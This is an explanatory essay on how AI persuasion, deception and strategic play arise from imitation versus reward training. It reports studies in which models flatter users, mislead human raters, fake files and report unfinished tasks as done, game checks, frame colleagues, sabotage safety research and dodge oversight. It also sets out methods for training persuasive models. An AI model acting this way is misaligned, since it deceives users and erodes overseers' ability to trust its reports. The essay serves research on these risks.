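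Two methods used similar evidence about what persuades people. Imitating successful conversations had almost no effect, but using a reward model that learned to predict success raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Imitation may have failed because the data was noisy. Many of the 9,000 conversations probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and copying the model's side of them would teach little about persuasion. A reward model that also learns from failed conversations can average out some of this noise.

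The test wasn't entirely even, since the reward model was trained on six times as many conversations. It also didn't include reinforcement learning, because the reward model only chose among 12 drafts and didn't change the model that wrote them. Training against the reward model might have produced a larger gain or led to reward hacking. The researchers suggest that the method helped commercial models less because their drafts were similar, so choosing among them made less difference.

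### More claims, less accuracy

Instructions to argue with facts worked better than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

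A fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them more persuasive.

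The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong when they do. A reward based only on the change in opinion doesn't penalise those errors. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics similarly rewarded extra content in medical answers even as the answers became less accurate.

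### Models against paid persuaders

A program can immediately check whether someone picks a particular answer in a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. Claude's lead was 10 points when the assigned answer was wrong and 3 points when it was right. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant advantage overall.

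Claude's lead also shrank as quiz takers gained practice, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly 1 point with each of the ten questions. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a wrong answer that Claude argued for, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

More recent models have faced stronger opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy:

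| Persuader | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader, 9.9 points, was well below the models' average.

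The models' advantage came largely from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

For the trial, the researchers gave these models instructions but no special training in persuasion. Wide factual knowledge and fast writing, which come largely from imitation and computing power, may therefore be enough to beat experts in a text conversation. Each company's training may still matter. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

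### Has persuasion grown quickly?

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points in the *Levers* trial, and the models in the later trial averaged about 13. The trials used different issues and instructions, so this small difference may not be growth. Over a similar period, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

Shifts in opinion, measured in percentage points, can't be compared directly with hours of work, and people's reluctance to change their minds may limit how persuasive any model can be. Even so, the slow growth in persuasion is what we would expect under the verifiability hypothesis, because there is plenty of text to learn from but only a slow, noisy way to check whether persuasion worked.

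Other evidence suggests that persuasiveness depends on general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were better at changing participants' opinions, and that reasoning models were especially effective. But in the *Levers* trial, larger commercial models weren't reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results vary widely when models are compared with human persuaders, largely because of differences in context.

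### Changing opinions and changing actions

A developer who wanted to reward persuasion would have to choose between measuring what people report and what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address. Conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

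Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A strategy that combined several techniques gained 23.7 points. Models trained on survey answers might therefore learn to change people's opinions without getting them to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions, but they compared only eight strategies, which is too few to settle this. The correlation they measured, 0.18, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The contrasting results for the information strategy are better evidence that changing opinions and changing actions are different goals.

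Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the trial with professional canvassers, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier tests of political action.

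### Practising on simulated listeners

The cheapest way to get more feedback is to replace people with a model that simulates a listener. Developers can reset the simulated listener to the same opinion as often as they want and run thousands of copies in parallel, which would satisfy Karpathy's conditions for practice.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a larger Llama model. The trained model became more persuasive, and some of the improvement carried over to Mistral and Qwen listeners, so it hadn't only learned to exploit the weaknesses of one model. It was still less persuasive than the leading models.

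Later work scores each turn instead of only the final result. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the researchers estimate the listener's belief from its token probabilities after every reply. In simplified form, the reward for turn t is

r_t = b_t − b_{t−1}

where b_t is the strength of the listener's belief after that turn. If belief goes from 40% to 47%, then to 45% and finally to 60%, the rewards are +7, −2 and +15. They add up to the total change, 20 points, but they also show which reply helped and which one did harm. The trained model again did well with simulated listeners that it hadn't met in training.

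This is useful only if the simulated listener behaves like a person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary language models playing the listener can be too responsive to naive persuasion and much easier to persuade in one direction than the other. A listener with explicit beliefs and rules for updating them matched some human patterns better and ranked the persuaders differently, so the choice of simulator can change which persuader looks best. The paper leaves open whether persuaders that do well in simulation also do well with people.

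*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared individual people with LLM simulations of them and found three systematic differences in how the two updated their beliefs. The simulations showed promise only when the model was given the person's true initial belief, and even then they drifted away from it over successive updates. Rewards based on a long simulated conversation could therefore favor arguments that would never persuade a real person.

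Developers could correct the simulator with occasional human trials, much as Lin and colleagues updated their predictor of research results with real experiments. Records from persuasion trials would be valuable for this, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of its trial transcripts with outsiders, partly because Hackenburg and colleagues warn that transcripts labelled with their outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model.

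### Sales, engagement and effects that fade

Companies can also reward a model for making a sale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People who used a search engine with sponsored books near the top picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. The rate was 61.2% with a chatbot that tried to persuade them and 26.8% with one that only listed sponsored books first, so most of the increase came from what the persuasive chatbot wrote.

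An online shop could record such choices within minutes, at almost no cost and for millions of customers, so rewards could probably improve selling faster than any other kind of persuasion. But a developer who rewarded clicks wouldn't be measuring whether customers were satisfied with what they chose. When participants could exchange their book for $1, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to keep it than the others. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share of them who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

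Engagement data is even more plentiful, but it can work against political persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

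The chatbot that was secretly meant to persuade people about basic income mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of those people never saw an argument. Ordinary use would therefore give a developer little data on what persuades people. Participants with the persuasive chatbot sent about as many messages as others but were less willing to keep using it after the study, so rewarding continued use might discourage this kind of persuasion.

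Ordinary training on human preferences may discourage open advocacy too. Velez and colleagues generated a subtle reply and an openly persuasive one to each of 437 messages, and a standard reward model scored the subtle replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Engagement data is a much better reward for teaching a model to persuade people to keep talking, though rewarding users' approval can also teach it to flatter or mislead them.

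Another weakness of rewards that arrive quickly is that the effects of persuasion fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

Training a model to change minds permanently would mean waiting months for each score, and the scores would be much harder to learn from. If differences between arguments shrink as much as the overall effect did, while people's answers vary as much as before, detecting those differences takes (12.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many participants. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, tried to avoid the wait by penalising a model when a simulated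 donor later backed out, which reduced retractions, but only among simulated donors.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In April 2025, before most of these trials, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The first version covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

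OpenAI tracks an ability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be seriously injured, or if economic losses would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed when it announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

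Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, since it usually works gradually and its effects often fade. OpenAI also wanted more automated tests to keep up with frequent releases, but a persuasion trial needs thousands of people. Skills that are slow to check are hard to train and to monitor.

Critics objected to the removal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, said he was "definitely not okay with" it and noted that persuasion hadn't even become one of the framework's research categories, which cover risks OpenAI is still learning to measure. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

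Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained instead that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. One reason to care is that, in the *Levers* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, then used it to make a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025. OpenAI has also brought the category back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

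## Is deception learned from text or from rewards?

A model can persuade someone using only true statements, but deception means leaving them with a false belief. Researchers disagree about which behavior counts as deception, and a study with a wider definition will find more of it. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) counts any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for the speaker's advantage. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) also counts silence when a model holds back information that others need.

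A model's ability to deceive also differs from its propensity, or how readily it deceives. A model that is honest in ordinary use may still write a convincing swindler for a novelist. A much weaker model may constantly make false claims that nobody believes.

Imitation could teach a model how to deceive. People lie in novels, emails and court transcripts, and a model can better predict what a swindler will write next if it tracks what the victim believes. Rewards can teach deception without any example to copy. If a grader gives credit for work that looks finished, training reinforces whatever makes work look finished, including dishonest methods.

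*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. It is unclear whether GPT-4's size, its training text or its training on human feedback made the difference.

### Steinhardt's argument

In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, tried to predict from two general principles whether models would become deceptive. The first is that if an ability would lower a model's training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little sign of it. The second is that as models grow and learn from more data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones.

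Steinhardt applied these principles to models that human raters reward. He defined deception as fooling the rater instead of doing the task, when this earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require intent. He thought the text that models imitate contains plenty of politeness and flattery but much less about how to deceive someone outright, such as how to work out which sources that person is likely to check. Models could learn this from raters' feedback, so he expected more deception as companies collected more feedback. Longer conversations would also make deception easier, because they reveal more about the rater.

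Raters punish the lies they catch. Suppose they score answers from 1 to 7, and let H be the score for a good honest answer (6), D the score for a deceptive answer that fools them (6.5) and C the score for one that doesn't (1). Deception earns more on average if the chance of fooling the rater is above

(H − C) / (D − C) = (6 − 1) / (6.5 − 1) ≈ 91%

*Emergent deception and emergent optimization* argues that overt deception could appear suddenly. A model would earn more reward by staying honest if it could fool raters 90% of the time, but more by lying if it could fool them 92% of the time. In practice, the change would be smoother, because some questions are easier to lie about than others. Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that deception and long-term planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

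The first principle fits flattery well. Steinhardt cites work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models repeated users' opinions back to them, even when trained only to predict text. The principle is less useful for predicting elaborate lies. If an ability helps predict only a tiny share of the text, a model may learn it very late, and Steinhardt allows that the model may never learn it.

The 91% threshold assumes the model has a good honest answer to give. If it can't do the task and raters give an admission of failure 2 points, deception earns more on average once the chance of fooling them exceeds 18%. If a verifier instead gives 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else, any chance of fooling it raises the model's expected reward. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model tries. If earlier training has made lies extremely rare, a more capable model may seldom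 try one, and so may never learn that lying now earns more reward.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary rewards would teach models to mislead people. They used two models with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Both learned from human examples first and then from imperfect rewards:

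- **Questions.** A reward model scored each response. In one version, it had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and in another from general chat preferences.
- **Programs.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, out of 34 on average. In a pilot study, people checking programs had usually written only two or three simple tests themselves.

The researchers then paid people to judge the models' work, with a bonus for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning.

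| | Questions (argument judgments) | Questions (chat preferences) | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of work approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved more of their work. The last row covers only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise in approval.

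Imitation and reward seem to have contributed different things. Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After reinforcement learning, they were more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model began to write tangled, hard-to-read code, so people had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

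Before this training, people rejected most of the wrong answers, so the model fooled them far less than 91% of the time. But when it didn't know the answer, it had no honest alternative, because it had to choose an answer and argue for it. That would explain why misleading arguments increased its reward even at a success rate so far below Steinhardt's threshold.

The models were small, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. The programming result is harder to explain by a lack of time, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them.

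### Flattery in GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

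Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting its evaluators' quirks to look better without improving its responses. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The model became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

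This is a company's account of its own mistake, so it is weaker evidence about causes than Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it matters because nobody set out to produce deception. A user can click thumbs-up within seconds, long before finding out whether the advice was good, so a reward based on that click measures how the answer feels. Models already learn some flattery from text, so the reward only had to make it more common.

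### What a better verifier can fix

Wen and colleagues also trained their models with rewards for actual correctness, checked against the answer key for questions and the full set of tests for programs. Accuracy improved, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. On programs, evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. With a better verifier, models earned much less reward for passing off bad work as good.

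But the answer key checked only the choice of answer. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. A verifier that ignores explanations doesn't reward a model for making them clear or honest. Similarly, tests can show that a program works, but they don't check an agent's claim to have reviewed every file.

A pass-or-fail score also gives a model no reason to admit failure, because an admission gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. If a developer instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission and −1 for a wrong answer, guessing scores higher on average than admitting failure only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The penalty works only if the verifier catches wrong answers. If it accepts half of them, guessing scores at least as well on average as admitting failure, even when the model has no chance of being right.

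Agents often hide failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on tasks that they couldn't complete properly, for example because a file wouldn't download. On one task, Kimi K2 concealed the problem 97.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%. When a download failed, agents often created a fake file. GPT-5 did much better than the others on two of the five tasks, probably because OpenAI took specific measures against deception when developing it.

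More recent agents still make false claims. *AgentDecept* (2026) put models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 under pressure and found that falsification was the main kind of deception for most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. The researchers suggest that models with high rates may be quicker to report an unfinished action as a success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the tested models, also judged every case. Both studies show that the problem is common, but neither varied the training, so they don't show how much of it came from rewards.

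### When reward hacking spreads

In 2025 Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose checks the models could cheat. They reported that the models that learned to cheat also became dishonest more generally and misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety research. Some also tried to avoid oversight.

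Anthropic's models and training methods are private, so others have tried to reproduce the result on open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with known weaknesses. In one setup, they described the weaknesses in the models' instructions and told the models not to exploit them. In the other, they taught the models about the weaknesses through about 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. All four models learned to cheat in the first setup, but only the two Olmo models did in the second.

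The researchers then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The table gives the results for models that learned about the weaknesses from documents.

| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
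| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The framing test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the first row, so "broad" overstates the spread. In another set of runs, which combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable", but Golechha and colleagues found that consistent cheating did not consistently spread to other misbehavior.

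Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail, but the model could pass by cheating, for example by printing the expected outputs. Misbehaviour rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat, which suggests that the cheating was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

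The spread also depended on how the instructions described cheating. When they said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. The reward was the same in both conditions. A likely explanation is that the model has learned from text to associate cheating with bad character, and that rewarding the cheating brings the rest of the character with it unless the instructions break the link. (Golechha and colleagues tried similar instructions on their models and saw no measurable benefit.)

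Jose and Stastny then tried to break the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, led the cheating models to express those views. Text can therefore affect what models learn from rewards, though adding a new association seems easier than removing an old one.

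Developers can also fix the training tasks. In its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suggested that updated training environments were the reason. It also warned that reducing reward hacking was getting harder.

### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

A program can score deception in social-deduction games because the deceiver wins or loses. In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship. A few are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates and must avoid being voted out at meetings. A 2023 study of a similar game, *Hoodwinked*, found that more advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because they deceived the other players better.

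Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models, each game with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than other models, but only about as good at catching impostors. The reasoning models' developers had trained them with reinforcement learning on other tasks, so this training seems to improve deception more than detection.

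However, an impostor can win without fooling anyone. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measured beliefs in 8,718 games with 21 models by asking crewmates, before and after each meeting, for the probability that each player was an impostor. With every model, average suspicion of the impostors rose during meetings, by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Across models, a rating based on wins as an impostor correlated only 0.22 with success at lowering suspicion, and 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress. For crewmates, rating and detection correlated 0.81.

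Mirakhor's results for size also point the other way from the earlier study. Among open models, detection scores rose from 0.80 for the smallest group to 0.83 for the largest, while larger models were no better at deceiving. The data also includes three models that played both with and without extended reasoning:

| Model | Detection score, without → with reasoning | Rise in suspicion of impostors (percentage points), without → with reasoning |
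|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | 3.4 → 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | 7.8 → 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | 3.7 → 5.6 |

In all three cases, reasoning was associated with better detection and less successful deception. But the models played against copies of themselves, so an impostor that could reason also faced crewmates that could reason, and it may have lied just as well as an impostor that couldn't. Suspicion also rises when other players report what they saw. An impostor whose statements reduced that suspicion by half would still appear to fail by this measure, because there was no silent impostor to compare it with.

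Mirakhor's matches between different models avoid part of this problem, and they also showed detection improving with model size while deception didn't. The reasoning models in the 2025 study may therefore have won by planning their kills and surviving better. *MINDGAMES* (2026) found a related problem in Secret Mafia, another hidden-role game, where a model's ranking could reflect how well it coped with opponents' errors as much as its skill.

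The rules of the game also greatly affect who wins. In Mirakhor's games between copies of one model, crewmates won about 94% of the time against one impostor in a group of five, but only 46% against two in a group of six. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) describes 1,100 games with Llama 3.2, in which impostors won more often than crewmates. The impostors mostly gave vague answers and rarely told outright lies. They deceived more under pressure from other players, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning.

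Developers could train models on these games, since a computer can run them repeatedly and score the results. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a Werewolf system that combined GPT-4 with a policy trained on rewards. When playing the deceptive role, the system won as often as human players did. But rewarding wins reinforces any strategy that wins, which in *Among Us* may be careful killing rather than deception. To train deception, a developer would have to reward changes in the other players' beliefs, as some persuasion researchers already do with simulated listeners.

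### How much depends on the test?

Nobody tells the impostors in *Among Us* to deceive, but their role gives them an obvious reason to, so the game is a poor test of their propensity to deceive. Casey and colleagues' game gives no agent a deceptive role. Four agents choose among three food rooms and one death room. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and it can get the top score either by warning the others and agreeing who goes where or by keeping quiet.

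Eight recent models each played the informed agent 49 times. They deceived the others in 73% of all games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Some of this deception was silence, which a narrower definition would leave out. Grok mostly said nothing or went along with a plan that put someone in the death room, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Within each company's range, the more capable models weren't more honest.

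Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the researchers added a sentence telling all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Steinhardt's threshold may explain this, since silence is easier to notice when everyone expects a warning. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. This is evidence against the idea that the models deceived others only because little was at stake, although they may still have treated the scenario as a game.

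Training also changes a model's propensity to deceive. Casey and colleagues tried two ways of making an open Qwen model more honest in the same game. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran cut deception to 0%, and further training on honest answers cut it to 6%. A drop in how often models deceive therefore doesn't show that they have become less able to deceive.

Some researchers think that most known cases of strategic deception reflect the design of the tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated four of seven pieces of evidence weakly plausible, two speculative and one weakly implausible. It objected that most studies prompt the model to deceive or strongly guide it toward deception. In slides on their *Among Us* study, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso similarly say that getting models to deceive is surprisingly hard,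 and that most tests force a situation or a persona on them.

This objection is weak against the evidence on misleading raters and flattery, because nobody instructed Wen and colleagues' models or GPT-4o to deceive, and imperfect feedback was enough to produce the behavior. It is much stronger against scenarios that give a model a goal and an obvious reason to lie. If models score higher on next year's scenarios, they may have become more deceptive, or researchers may have become better at writing tempting situations. Running the same scenarios on old and new models would help distinguish these explanations.

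## Will strategic ability grow as fast as mathematics and programming?

An impostor in *Among Us* may win through careful planning rather than lies, and such planning is part of strategy. Strategy here means choosing actions to reach a distant goal while other people pursue goals of their own. Its parts have very different verifiers:

| Part of strategy | What shows success | Wait for the result | Can a model practise thousands of times? |
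|---|---|---|---|
| Games | The rules decide who won | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | Days to years | Yes, on past questions |
| Simulated businesses | The final balance | Hours | Yes |
| Real decisions | Later events, with luck mixed in | Months to decades | No |

If verifiability predicts growth, models should improve quickly at the first three and slowly at real decisions, unless practice on the others transfers.

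### Diplomacy and the conventions of self-play

The board game Diplomacy is a useful test because winning it takes cooperation as well as competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. On each turn they negotiate in private, write orders for their units and reveal the orders simultaneously. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, but players are free to break their promises.

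If a game ends in a draw, a common scoring system gives each player a share based on C, the number of centres that player holds:

score = C² / (sum of all players' C²)

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

Much of the research uses a version of Diplomacy in which players can communicate only through their moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes Meta's first strong program for this version, SearchBot, which combined a network trained to imitate human games with a search one turn ahead. SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website.

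The obvious next step was to train without human games, as AlphaZero had. In a balanced game between two opponents, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold when players need allies. Suppose two players can take a province if one attacks and the other supports, and either can take either role. A program playing against copies of itself might settle on the northern player attacking, while people expect the southern player to. Either convention works when both players follow it, but if the program is paired with a person, they will both attack or both support, and fail every time. More self-play can't correct this, because the copies all share the same convention.

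*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found strong signs of this problem. Its program, DORA, learned without any human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, slightly less than an equal share. But DORA had become very good at playing with copies of itself, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

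Two versions of DORA, trained with the same method and reward but from different random starts, learned incompatible ways to play. When one version played among six copies of the other, it scored 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone. DORA's low score against SearchBot therefore need not mean that it was the weaker player. A program that started from human games and then improved through self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

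### Keeping self-play close to human play

Meta's solution was to reward winning but penalise moves that people would be unlikely to make. In simplified form, the program chooses each move with probability

π(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

Here τ is the probability a network trained on human games assigns to the move, Q is the program's estimate of the move's expected score, and λ sets how closely the program follows human play. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but the expected score is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. The program then plays B about 15% of the time if λ is 0.1 and about 94% of the time if λ is 0.01.

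*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this rule during self-play to train two versions of a program, Diplodocus. The program models other players as following human habits to varying degrees, but uses a very low λ for most of its own moves, so it searches for the best response to roughly human behaviour. Meta then tested four programs in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

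| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for unlikely human moves | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against a network imitating people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, so the results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and it came from adding human data to a task that already had a perfect verifier. Human games were a starting point that Go programs could later do without, but a Diplomacy program still needs them after it has become strong, because they are also evidence about what the other players will do.

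### What Cicero achieved

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game with conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it chose its moves and messages:

1. A network trained on human games predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusted those predictions for what would benefit each player, then chose Cicero's move. It valued positions using a network trained by self-play, with the penalty for straying from human play.
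3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote a message that fitted the planned moves. It had learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games.
4. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

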